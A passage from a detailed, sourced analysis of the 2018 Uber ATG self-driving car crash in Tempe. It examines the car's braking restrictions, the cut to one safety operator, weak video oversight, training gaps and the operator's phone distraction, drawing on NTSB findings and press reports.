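| Up to 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds, jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once from 1.2 seconds | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once from 1.2 seconds | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

These estimates leave out any brake delay, which would make the real results worse. They also start from zero deceleration, although the car was already slowing at about 1.2 m/s² for its turn. Starting from that rate would lower the 35 mph figure to about 30 mph.

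The estimates also assume Herzberg was standing still at the point of impact, but she was walking. Braking at once at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by a little over 0.4 seconds, in which she would have walked about two and a half feet. The damage was slightly towards the passenger side, the side she was walking to, so the extra distance might have mattered. This calculation is too simple to show whether she and the bicycle would have cleared the car.

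An outside estimate gives a useful comparison. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the 1.3 seconds that the preliminary report gave. This matches braking at 6.5 m/s², the emergency threshold in the same report. Humphreys held the time fixed, but a braking car takes longer to arrive and so has longer to brake. Holding the distance fixed instead gives about 17 mph. (The laboratory's page credits "the Volvo system" with recognising the emergency. It was ATG's software, as Volvo's was off.)

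Impact energy is proportional to the square of speed. At 35 mph the car would have had about four fifths of the energy it had at 39 mph, and at 23 mph only a little over a third. The jerk limit gets much less attention than action suppression, but it determined whether braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have made a modest or a large difference.

Removing any one of ATG's restrictions would therefore have achieved little that night. Without action suppression, the software would have gone straight to the last step of its rule and sounded the alert a second earlier, but it would still not have braked hard. If ATG had allowed braking to soften a collision but kept the one-second wait, the brakes would have had 0.2 seconds to act and, under the jerk limit, would have cut the car's speed by well under 1 mph. Dropping the wait as well would still have left an impact at 30 to 35 mph. ATG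 needed to change all three restrictions together to get a large reduction in impact speed from its own software, though leaving City Safety on might have been enough by itself.

### Was it reasonable to hold back?

ATG told the NTSB that it used action suppression because it feared false alarms, in which the software detected a nonexistent hazard and the car made an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber said it restricted emergency braking to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior".

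This argument is a serious one when the car is a prototype, because software that misread Herzberg so often could presumably also mistake something harmless for an obstacle. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² for no reason at 45 mph endangers whoever is behind it. ATG's fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not report how many of those cars had braked unexpectedly, if any, so these figures show only that rear-end collisions were the fleet's most common kind. Still, it is easy to see why ATG's engineers would not want more of them.

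The argument for suppression also assumed that a competent operator was watching. An attentive operator would see that the road was clear in most false alarms and let the car continue, but would brake in a real emergency. Suppression gave the operator time to make this judgement and the software time to check its own judgement.

The NTSB accepted part of this. It wrote that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since developers expect a system under development to make errors. It objected to combining suppression with a rule against braking to lessen an unavoidable crash, because together they reduced the number of safeguards. It formally found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also argued that the danger posed by a prototype's known weaknesses depends on what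 other protections are in place.

The false-alarm argument does not support the mitigation rule very well. It is strongest at the moment of detection, when the software has the least evidence that the hazard is real. A second later, the software has had time to check and a false detection has had time to disappear, so if the object is still there, the case for braking is stronger. Yet if the collision had become unavoidable by then, ATG's rule called for only a gentle slowdown. The NTSB's reports give no separate reason for this choice.

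Fear of extreme manoeuvres also does not explain why the car gave no alert when the one-second suppression began, even though ATG wanted the operator to use that second to take control. A false alert, unlike unnecessary hard braking, does not cause a rear-end collision. Frequent false alerts would be a nuisance, and people learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong, so there was a case for keeping them rare. The strength of that case depends on how often the software detected emergencies, and the NTSB's reports give no figures for this.

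### What ATG changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed on 20 December 2018, it had changed each part of the arrangement, as the NTSB describes:

- Volvo's FCW and AEB, including pedestrian detection, now stayed on while ATG's system was driving.
- ATG had abolished action suppression. It first shortened the period to less than a second, testing the effect, and then removed it.
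- The software now braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the speed of impact.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.

The NTSB reports no change to the 7 m/s² ceiling. According to its automation report, ATG was already preparing some of its wider technical changes before the crash, but the report doesn't specify which.

ATG told investigators that removing suppression had not increased false alarms or unnecessary hard braking. If fear of false alarms was the main obstacle, this suggests that ATG could have removed suppression sooner. But ATG had also improved its path prediction, so the new software probably had fewer false alarms to suppress. It was also testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, under the new limits, the car could stop in about 11 metres, compared with 42 metres for the old software at 45 mph. Far fewer situations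 are emergencies for a car that can stop in 11 metres, so the result does not show whether the Tempe cars could safely have done without suppression at the speeds they were driving.

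## Why was one person the only remaining safeguard?

ATG's case for withholding hard braking depended on an attentive person in the driver's seat. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, the company went from two people in each car to one. It also did very little to check whether the remaining person was paying attention.

### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined ATG in June 2017, two people rode in every test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other, the "event tagger", sat alongside with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. Vasquez began her training as a tagger. ATG merged the two jobs in September and October, and on 25 October she started working alone.

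ATG told the NTSB that it put one operator in each car because the dashboard tablet had made tagging simple enough for the person in the driver's seat to do, and because one-person crews let the company run more cars. Tempe had 40 cars and 254 operators in ten shift teams. Each team had about 25 people, enough to crew 12 cars in pairs or 25 cars with one operator each. CityLab (2018) reported that the fleet had driven one million autonomous miles by September 2017 and two million by December.

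Uber gave CityLab a somewhat different explanation. A spokeswoman said that the company could do the second operator's note-taking from the car's logs once the car was back at base, and that keeping the car safe had never been that operator's job. Neither claim fits the investigators' evidence well. The driver's-seat operator still had to tag events on the road, so not all of the work had moved to the office. The NTSB's operations report lists the second operator's duties as including calling out road signs and helping to navigate. They also included identifying abnormal driving by the car, which made the second operator a safeguard.

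The NTSB accepted that the tablet made tagging simpler, but concluded that combining the two operators' jobs still gave the remaining operator more to do, because she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a safeguard, since a second operator could have spotted a hazard and acted, and their presence would have reminded the driver's-seat operator of her responsibilities.

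A second person might not have seen Herzberg in time, because a tagger with a laptop also looks down. The second person's role as a reminder seems the more important loss. Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and watching one would have been much harder beside a colleague whom ATG encouraged to report rule-breaking. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, told CityLab that he always has a second person in the car when he tests automated vehicles, even though he tests on closed tracks.

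ATG also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, and Vasquez had picked up her last customer in October. Within a few weeks she had gone from sharing the car with a colleague, and sometimes with customers, to riding alone around a loop.

### Cameras that supervisors rarely watched

Every test car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat. Soon after the crash, Uber told CityLab that it monitored operators through spot-checks of this footage, self-reporting and reports from colleagues. It also said it had a zero-tolerance policy on using devices in a moving car.

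ATG told NTSB investigators that it spot-checked operators infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. It could not document how often it did so, because it kept a record only when it found an infraction. Oversight therefore depended largely on operators reporting each other, and ATG had recently removed the second operator from the car, the colleague best placed to report a violation.

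Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG found from the videos that 18 operators had broken its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Under the company's disciplinary policy, physically using a phone while operating a test car was a "critical" infraction that led to dismissal. Some of the 18 may have done something milder, but half of them apparently kept their jobs after an offence for which Uber claimed zero tolerance. Eighteen is also a minimum, since ATG mostly looked at videos only when someone had raised a concern.

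Investigators found no evidence that anyone at ATG had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had no disciplinary record. ATG had given her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, when she began working alone. The bonus was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether an operator watches the road.

Checking a ten-minute clip of each operator every week would have meant watching about 42 hours of video, or a little over two and a half hours for each of Tempe's 16 supervisors. On the night of the crash, Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, so ten minutes of video from that drive would almost certainly have raised questions. However, the phone was out of the camera's view, and a reviewer would have had to tell glances at it from glances at the tablet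 above it. A check before the crash could have caught her only if she had behaved the same way on earlier shifts, which nobody has established.

The NTSB also criticised ATG for putting the phone rule in a general policy booklet instead of a separate document for operators to sign. This seems a lesser failing, because Vasquez had signed an agreement to follow the company's driver policies, and the NTSB noted posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe that banned phones in the left seat.

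Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, attributed automation complacency to the company as well as the operator. In a statement attached to the final report, he wrote that ATG had dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well". ATG did not give that as a reason, but complacency fits the behavior of its supervisors, who had a camera on each operator and seldom looked at the footage.

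### A company without a safety department

ATG had more than 1,000 employees at the time of the crash, but no operational safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who was in charge of running the tests, also had to assess their risk, despite lacking experience in safety management.

ATG had a technical "System Safety" team, according to the NTSB's operations report, and Uber had a separate safety team for its ride-hailing business. For general guidance, ATG relied on Uber's list of company values, including "We do the right thing. Period."

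The NTSB compared ATG's practice with a *safety management system*, a formal, company-wide way of managing risk that has four parts and is common in aviation.

| Part | What it is for | What the NTSB found at ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Setting out methods, processes and who is responsible | No safety plan, and patchy use of existing policies such as drug testing |
| Safety risk management | Deciding when the company needs new protections or has to change old ones | Too few backup protections for testing an unfinished system on public roads |
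| Safety assurance | Checking continually that protections work, and looking for new risks | Poor oversight of operators, although ATG had the cameras to do it |
| Safety promotion | Building a safety culture through training and communication | No individual sign-off on policies, and supervisors who applied some of them only sporadically |

Under the risk management part of a safety management system, ATG would have had to list everything the second operator contributed and find a replacement for each item before removing that person. The tablet replaced the note-taking, but ATG did not replace the second person watching the road or the effect of having a colleague present. Under the safety assurance part, ATG would then have compared videos from before and after October 2017 to see whether operators looked away more when they were alone.

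The NTSB used drug testing to show how loosely ATG applied its policies. A supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash but did not ask Vasquez to take the drug test that ATG's policy required. The board found that impairment played no part in the crash, so the lapse is relevant only as evidence about the company.

ATG may not have been unusual. In his testimony *Highly Automated Vehicles*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told a US Senate committee that the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests.

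### Warnings from inside

On 13 March 2018, five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing-operations group, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, and its vice-president of software. Miller warned that the software was dangerous, that operators lacked proper training, and that ATG kept some who repeatedly made mistakes. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. The Information published the email that December.

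SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes a manager's claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", and adds that he left Uber in March, the month he sent the email. According to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), he also proposed putting a co-driver back in each vehicle. Less than a week before the crash, he was asking ATG's leaders to reverse the change ATG had made in the autumn.

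*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information checked the claims with current and former employees. The email is therefore good evidence of what Miller believed and told his superiors. His individual claims are still allegations, and the NTSB's final report does not mention them. The NTSB's crash count also looks much lower than Miller's. It lists 37 crashes and incidents for the fleet over about a year and a half, and the test car hit something in only two of them. Miller's rate would mean about 14 damaged cars in February alone.

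The two figures may measure different things. The NTSB's covers only cars in autonomous mode, whereas Miller may have included damage from manual driving or from manoeuvring at the depot. He may also have counted other vehicles, since *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes him as head of the company's self-driving truck operations.

The five days between the email and the crash were too few to retrain anyone, so the email isn't evidence that ATG's leaders knew about the problem for months and did nothing. They could have put two people in each car almost immediately, but only by running fewer cars.

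Two former operators described the job to CityLab shortly after the crash. Ryan Kelley had started in Pittsburgh, and the other, who spoke anonymously, had worked in Tempe. Uber had fired both earlier that year, Kelley for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputes, and the Tempe operator for using his phone in a moving car. The firings gave them reason to be critical of Uber, but both thought Vasquez bore much of the blame.

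Operators described shifts of eight to ten hours repeating the same loops, with one scheduled half-hour break. Kelley said he felt pressure from some managers to skip rests and add miles. Uber replied that operators could stop for 10 to 15 minutes whenever needed. The Tempe operator, who had driven the same loop as Vasquez, said that an hour or two could pass without him having to take over, and that a person begins to think that "if anything happens, the car is going to react".

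That is one man's recollection, and he had lost his job for the same kind of lapse. But the NTSB similarly concluded from its own evidence that ATG had not adequately recognised the risk of operators becoming complacent and had no effective way to counter it.

### What ATG changed

When ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in every car and called them "mission specialists". The specialist in the driver's seat now only watches the road and takes over when necessary. The specialist in the passenger seat tags events and monitors the road and the system. Uber had said the passenger seat never had that kind of safety role.

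A new camera system tracks whether the person in the driver's seat is looking at the road. If they look away for several seconds, it sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. ATG also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift, with a compulsory break after two. It restricted testing to 25 mph on its one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, a precaution that doesn't depend on the operator's attention.

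The company also set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management. It moved the operational safety and training teams there from the operations department, so they no longer answered to the people running the tests. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. ATG began building a safety management system, which it expected to finish by 2024.

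The NTSB found only that adding a second operator and attention monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight, and it recommended that ATG complete the safety management system. The report has no data on whether operators watched the road more after these changes.

In 2020, Efrati, a reporter at The Information, described an email from another manager to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The manager complained that the car still struggled with simple routes and said someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us". Like Miller's email, this was one employee's view.

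### Engineers and operators

The engineers who set the braking limits worked far from the operators who had to make up for those limits. ATG did its core development in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, while the Tempe operation mainly ran the cars. Vasquez was an hourly worker there, on a shift from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. Operators still sent their tags to the engineers, and each shift had a briefing on the latest software.

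ATG had switched off Volvo's braking because of technical conflicts, withheld its own for fear of false alarms, and removed the second operator to run more cars. Each decision made the driver's-seat operator more important, but ATG had no safety manager and no safety plan, so nobody was specifically responsible for assessing the combined effect and telling the operators. An engineer could have set a one-second wait on the assumption that operations would supply an attentive person, and a manager could have cut the crew without knowing how much the software left to whoever remained. These examples are inferred from how ATG was organised, and the NTSB did not establish what any individual assumed.

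Operators were unlikely to work out the action suppression rule from driving. The anonymous Tempe operator told CityLab that the cars sometimes braked for steam rising from a pothole, and both men were surprised that the car had not reacted to Herzberg. From the driver's seat, the car seemed too ready to brake. When action suppression worked as ATG intended, the false alarm disappeared within a second and the operator felt nothing. An operator could therefore drive the loop for months without discovering the rule, and would have to learn it from the people who wrote it.

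## What had the operator been taught, and what could she know in the moment?

ATG's operators could not learn the system's braking rules by driving, so anything Vasquez knew about those rules must have come from the company. The NTSB's final report lists her "knowledge of the ADS operation" among the factors that neither caused nor contributed to the crash. The agency wrote that Vasquez had received training and was "knowledgeable in the operation and functionality of the ADS".

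The NTSB's finding rules out the crudest version of the popular account, in which ATG put an untrained person in charge of a machine she did not understand. It is harder to tell how much more the finding establishes, because the only evidence the NTSB cites for her knowledge is that she had been through training. For fatigue, which is covered in the same list, it cites interviews, phone records and witness accounts.

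The phrase "operation and functionality" could mean only that Vasquez knew how to engage the ADS, what it did on the road and how to take over from it. It could also mean that she knew the software's weaknesses, since the NTSB writes elsewhere that the system "lacked the functionality to assign a goal of jaywalking". The narrower reading seems safer because the final report never lists the limitations that ATG taught or describes any attempt to find out which of them Vasquez could have named. The formal finding also mentions only operation, not functionality.

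### Three weeks in July 2017

ATG required new operators to meet a minimum age, have one to three years' driving experience and a reasonably clean recent driving record, and pass a criminal background check and a written test of driving knowledge. None of these requirements concerned automation, so an operator's understanding of the system depended mainly on the training course that followed. The table shows the standard course, as the NTSB's final report describes it, alongside the dates that the NTSB's operations report gives for Vasquez.

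| Stage | What ATG taught | Where and when Vasquez took it |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Three days on policies, procedures and company values; two days getting used to the test vehicle and driving it manually | Tempe, 5–7 July 2017 |
| Closed course | Vehicle handling, decisions in critical situations, drills with pedestrians, operating the ADS, the system's limitations, the operator's required tasks, tagging; then a written test and a driving test | Pittsburgh, 10–14 July |
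| Home base | The local test routes, and drives on public roads with a mentor, who either approved the trainee or asked for more training | Tempe, 17–28 July |

Vasquez's first training block lasted three days instead of the standard five, and her last took two weeks instead of one. The NTSB does not say how ATG rearranged the material.

Nearly all the training relevant to the crash took place during the week in Pittsburgh. In five days, trainees had to learn about the ADS, its limitations and their own duties, practise emergency handling on a track, and pass both tests. The NTSB does not record how many hours trainees spent on the limitations, or what questions about them were on the written test. With so much else to cover, it can't have been many hours.

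Some of the drills came close to what happened on N. Mill Avenue. Trainees on the closed course met motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, and ATG designed the exercises to make them scan for people crossing away from crosswalks as well as on them. Vasquez had also met real ones. She and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the ADS was driving, according to the factual part of the final report. (The analysis later in the same report says "occasionally".)

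Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that during the week in Pittsburgh, trainers programmed the cars to make mistakes, and recruits had to take control quickly. The NTSB leaves this out. ATG dropped recruits who did badly. Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw the training of new operators in Tempe, remembered Vasquez taking the course so seriously that she seemed stressed.

The evidence about the course comes from people with an interest in it. The NTSB's operations group consisted of one of its own investigators and ATG's head of system safety, and it took Vasquez's training record from the company's files. Wired's story depends heavily on former employees and on Vasquez, who was awaiting trial when it appeared. Its reporter, Lauren Smiley, interviewed her for seven hours and cold-called dozens of past and present Uber employees, according to Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky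 maze of blame*. The two accounts agree on the main point, even though the company and its former operator had opposite reasons to distort it. An operator who has had to correct errors introduced on purpose, and has practised watching for people who step into the road, knows that the car can fail and that her job is to intervene when it does.

### From the course to the night shift

Vasquez finished the course nearly eight months before the crash, and both her job and the software changed in that time. In October 2017, ATG retrained her to work alone, but the NTSB does not say what the retraining covered. Barentine told Wired that he had to retrain the workforce in a hurry. He said a solo operator would normally test only more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change. He also recalled that managers' regular ride-alongs in Tempe seemed to fall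 away. On those rides, a supervisor could have noticed that an operator had misunderstood something.

The software in the crash car was version 2018.071.3p1. The middle number looks like a day of the year, though the NTSB does not confirm this. If it is, ATG built that version on 12 March 2018, six days before the crash. Anything Vasquez had learned in Pittsburgh about the system's limits was about a much older version. The NTSB does not say in its reports when ATG introduced action suppression, the one-second wait before emergency braking, so the rule may not have existed when she took the course.

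ATG could keep operators up to date through a software briefing on every shift. Operators also had to evaluate new versions on the road, and each shift ended with a debrief of 10 to 15 minutes. Vasquez took further training classes after the initial course. She seems to have been curious about the cars, as a supervisor told Wired that she would come to her manager's desk with observations and suggestions. She therefore had the opportunity to learn about changes, and seemingly the interest, if ATG announced them. No source describes what a briefing contained.

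### What operators heard about each limit

The table below lists five features of ATG's design that limited how the car could respond to someone like Herzberg. The most direct way to test the popular account is to check whether ATG told operators about each one.

The NTSB's final report, operations report and automation report explain the five limits, and Wired describes the training, but none of them records that operators learned of any of the limits from an instructor, a manual or a briefing. None records that ATG withheld them, either. The table gives the closest thing to evidence for each limit, and what an operator might have learned from experience.

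| Limit | Nearest evidence that operators knew | What driving could have shown them |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's FCW and AEB were off while the ADS drove | A course introduced after the crash covered Volvo's functions | Almost nothing, unless similar hazards arose in both modes |
| One-second wait in an emergency | The original course covered "the system's limitations" in general | Nothing, because no signal marked the wait and a false alarm that passed left no trace |
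| No hard braking merely to soften a crash | The same general teaching | Nothing short of a crash |
| Tracking history lost when the label changed | None | Perhaps a late or odd reaction, with no visible cause |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Drills with dummies crossing the road | Perhaps late reactions to jaywalkers |

Some of these omissions would be more surprising than others. ATG delayed braking for one second partly so that the operator could take control, so it had a strong reason to tell operators about the delay. An instructor could also have explained in one sentence that, under the rule against mitigation braking, a car that has not braked by the time a collision looks certain will not brake hard. The loss of tracking history is the least likely to have come up, because it concerns the inner workings of the software and would not have changed what an operator should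 do.

Volvo's functions were different because they switched off automatically, so nothing prompted operators to ask about them. If operators had needed to press a button at the start of every run to turn off the car's emergency braking, they would all have known about it within a day.

The jaywalking drills show that ATG expected people to cross between junctions and wanted operators to look out for them. They do not show whether instructors knew, or told trainees, that the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing there. It is also unclear whether the ADS was driving when trainees met the dummies. If it was, and trainers had programmed it to ignore them, Vasquez would have experienced a car that did not brake for a pedestrian.

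Other operators' reactions are weak evidence of what operators knew about the brakes. The two former operators who spoke to CityLab soon after the crash were surprised that the car had not reacted to Herzberg, but they were wondering how it could miss a person crossing an open road. A rule about the last second before impact would not have explained that, so their surprise does not establish that nobody had warned them the car could hold back from braking. When ATG's Tempe operators watched the police video together, one of them told Wired, most wondered what Vasquez had been looking at. That reaction shows they took watching the road to be her job, but it does not show what they knew about the brakes.

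Robbie Miller complained about operators' training in an email, but published accounts of the email do not identify any specific software limit that ATG had failed to explain.

The best evidence would be Vasquez's own answers. According to Wired, NTSB investigators interviewed her for about three hours in April 2018, with her lawyer and a lawyer for Uber present. The final report includes her statements about her phones, the tablet, her health and jaywalkers, but does not indicate whether anyone asked her what the car would do in an emergency. If investigators did ask, they apparently did not consider her answer important enough to include, which would fit their view that her knowledge played no part.

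### How much an operator needed to know

If operators were not told about the five limits, whether that mattered depends on which instruction they were following. The NTSB's documents contain two that are hard to reconcile.

The operations report describes a broad duty to take control "for any reason". An operator following it has little use for a list of software limits, because she brakes for what she sees, whatever the software is doing.

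The narrower expectation in the automation report was that she would step in during an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent. An operator who takes this seriously has to wait and judge. Waiting is sensible if the car will brake hard at the last moment and disastrous if it won't, so the rule about emergency braking is about the most important thing she could know.

The sources do not show which version of the duty trainees were taught. The broad one comes from the account of the training and the job, and the narrow one from a description of the software's emergency logic. It therefore seems more likely that the narrow duty was an assumption among engineers that operators never heard. If so, ATG taught operators a rule they could follow without knowing the design in detail, but built its software around a subtler division of labour that required such knowledge.

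### Clues from the course ATG introduced after the crash

Before ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it replaced the operator course. New recruits received at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they drove a test vehicle, and ATG added annual recertification. The NTSB lists the "functionality and limitations" of both the Volvo driver assistance and the ADS among the new course's topics. The NTSB describes the earlier course as covering the ADS's limitations, but does not say whether it covered Volvo's functions.

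The old course may have left out the Volvo functions. ATG's own review after the crash supports this. It recommended additional training to improve operators' "overall knowledge of the vehicle and self-driving system", which suggests that the company was not satisfied with what they knew.

However, the new course may have covered Volvo's functions for another reason. ATG now left them on while the ADS was driving, so they could brake the car during an autonomous run for the first time, and operators needed to know what was happening. The operations report describes the new training in connection with this change. The old course also included two days on the test vehicle and driving it manually, when Volvo's functions were on, so the subject may have come up then without being mentioned in the NTSB's summary.

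Pennsylvania's guidance may also explain the attention to limitations in general. ATG resumed testing in Pittsburgh, and the state's July 2018 guidance asked companies to explain how they told safety drivers about an automated system's operational limits. A company could submit a federal safety self-assessment instead, but a new course written that autumn would naturally have covered the topic by name.

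However, former operators who moved to the new job had to take at least 30 hours of extra training, which the NTSB says focused on driving skills and on communication between the two people in the car. If ATG had thought its existing operators were dangerously ignorant of the software's limits, the training would probably have focused mainly on those limits. Overall, the later training makes it somewhat more likely that the old course neglected Volvo's functions, but it is very weak evidence about whether ATG had taught the one-second wait or the rule against mitigation braking.

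### What reached the driver's seat

The evidence is much firmer on what Vasquez could have known about the car at a particular moment. The sensors detected Herzberg for 5.6 seconds, but the car alerted Vasquez to her only once, with a sound 0.2 seconds before the impact.

ATG had mounted a tablet on the dashboard, over Volvo's own central screen. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it. The NTSB describes no display of the objects the sensors had found, the labels the software had given them or the paths it predicted. Vasquez was not shown any of the changes in Herzberg's label, and no sound, light or message marked the start of action suppression.

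The tablet mostly passed information from the operator to the engineers. When an operator took over, two icons appeared for ten seconds, marked "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a harmless one, usually odd behaviour by the ADS. The operator was supposed to press one if she could. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber told investigators that operators also had to monitor diagnostic messages on the dashboard. These presumably concerned equipment faults, such as a failed sensor. After Vasquez last re-engaged the ADS that night, the tablet displayed nothing that needed a response.

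Vasquez told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data show no interaction with it at the time, and her phone records support a different explanation. Even if she was looking at the tablet, she would have seen a map with the car moving up N. Mill Avenue and no sign of the woman crossing the road. She could not have learned from it what the car had detected.

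The alert was also ambiguous, because ATG had designed the car to sound an alert and slow gently both before an unavoidable collision and when it reached the edge of its mapped area without the operator taking over. The NTSB does not say whether the two sounds differed. The ambiguity made no practical difference with 0.2 seconds left, but if a similar alert had come earlier, the operator would have needed to recognise it as a warning about something in the road.

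Training could not have filled this gap, because an operator cannot learn from a course that the software is mislabelling the person ahead of her at that moment.

### The check that disappeared with the second operator

Some of this information had once been available inside the car. According to Wired, the person in the driver's seat of a two-person crew was meant to call out what was ahead, such as a stop sign, a cyclist or a pedestrian on the left, while the person in the passenger seat checked on a laptop whether the system had detected it. The NTSB's description of the laptop does not mention this check. If Wired is right, the crews could continually compare what a person saw with what the software detected.

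The tablet that replaced the laptop did not show this comparison. Vasquez began training in the passenger seat, so she may well have learned something about how the software interpreted the road. By March 2018, she had neither the laptop nor anyone to read it to her.

A screen alone would not have been an adequate substitute, because it would have repeated the software's mistake about Herzberg. Between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before the impact, it would have shown an object either standing still or moving up the next lane, out of the car's way in both cases, which would have reassured an operator who trusted it. The laptop was useful because somebody was also looking through the windscreen and saying what was there. If that person had said "Pedestrian on the left" and the one with the laptop had stayed silent or replied "I've got a vehicle", they would have discovered the error.

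A crew may not have had time to do this. The software reclassified Herzberg several times in about a second, and calling out an object, finding it on a laptop and answering takes at least that long. The routine was probably better at teaching operators what the system tended to miss than at catching a single mistake in the last few seconds. Wired was also describing what crews did "ideally", and long shifts on a familiar loop would have weakened the habit.

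ATG's review after the crash recommended checking whether the tablet followed good practice for supervising a self-driving vehicle, and testing any change to the tablet before introducing it across the fleet. ATG had changed a safety-critical display across the fleet in the autumn of 2017, and the recommendation suggests that ATG had no formal process for approving such a change.

### Did the Volvo's behaviour in manual mode mislead her?

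An operator who has not been told about a limit will make an assumption instead. Two assumptions would have been particularly natural for Vasquez, and both would have led her to expect more of the car than it could do. They are hypotheses, because no source records her saying she held either one.

One possible misconception is that the Volvo's emergency braking worked all the time, when it worked only while a person was driving. Vasquez had logged 234 hours in test vehicles, 152 of them with the ADS engaged, which leaves about 82 hours of manual driving. Some of those hours may have been in ATG's older test cars, which were Ford Fusions. When she drove the Volvo manually, it would warn her about a pedestrian and brake if she did nothing. Engaging the ADS turned off both functions.

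People generally expect a car to be at least as well protected with more automation as with less. In one respect this car was less protected in automated mode, and an operator could have known that only by being told or reading about it. The belt tensioners and airbags stayed active in both modes, which would have made it even easier to assume that the factory safety equipment was unaffected.

However, she would first have needed to know what Volvo's system did. A driver wouldn't notice its functions until a collision was close, and nothing suggests that they ever activated while she was driving. She may never have thought about them. She could also have formed the same mistaken belief without knowing about Volvo's system, by assuming that a self-driving car must have its own emergency braking.

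### Did months of smooth driving mislead her?

The other natural assumption is that a car that drives well will also cope in an emergency. Vasquez had completed the Tempe loop 73 times with the ADS engaged. Those trips made up only 18 per cent of her driving hours, so her experience of the system was wider than the usual figure suggests. On the night of the crash, she told a police officer that the car had been working fine.

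Even a lot of routine driving is poor evidence of how a car will handle emergencies, because it rarely includes any. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that one loop in every thousand contained an event that called for very hard braking, and that the car would fail every time. An operator would still have about a 93 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 73) of completing 73 loops without meeting such an event. Her record would then look the same as that of an operator whose car could handle every emergency, and neither could tell from experience which car she had.

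ATG's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, so at one event per thousand loops it would have encountered about fifty. The company's logs could contain the answer even though no operator had learned it from experience, which is another reason operators had to get this knowledge from ATG.

Vasquez's earlier encounters with jaywalkers could have misled her. The software could predict a jaywalker's path as long as it kept recognising them as a pedestrian. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, which probably made her harder to recognise than most people on foot. If the car had slowed properly for several jaywalkers without bicycles, an operator would have had what seemed like good evidence that it could handle people in the road, but that evidence would not have applied to Herzberg. The NTSB does not say how the car behaved in those earlier encounters, or how often operators had to step in.

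Other operators describe trust growing in this way, including the former Tempe operator who spoke to CityLab. A Pittsburgh operator told Wired that it had been easier to concentrate in the early "wild bronco" days, when the cars misbehaved often and dramatically.

There is some evidence that Vasquez did not think the technology had improved much. *Serious safety lapses led to Uber's fatal self-driving crash, new documents suggest* (Hawkins, 2019) quotes the NTSB's notes of her interview, in which she said the change from two operators to one "seemed to be more a policy decision than an advancement in the technology" and connected it with the arrival of a new chief executive. Uber replied that it had made the decision before he came. Even if so, her remark suggests she did not believe ATG had left her alone because the car no longer needed much watching. However, she said this a month after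 the crash, which had given her good reason to think less of the car.

Her conduct does not establish what she believed. An operator who was sure the car would stop for anyone would be likely to look away from the road for seconds at a time, but many drivers do the same with a phone in an ordinary car, which they know will not steer or stop for them. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but a person can become complacent out of boredom and habit without believing anything false about the brakes.

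## Would an informed or alerted operator have prevented the crash?

Whether more knowledge could have helped Vasquez react in time depends less on what she believed about the brakes than on where she was looking in the last few seconds and how long a person watching the road would have had to respond.

### What was she looking at?

The NTSB concluded in its probable cause that the operator's personal phone took her eyes off the road throughout the trip. The main evidence is video from the camera facing the driver's seat, which investigators used to time her glances over the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time, nearly eleven minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest unbroken look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, along the same section of N. Mill Avenue where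 the car later hit Herzberg.

In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it.

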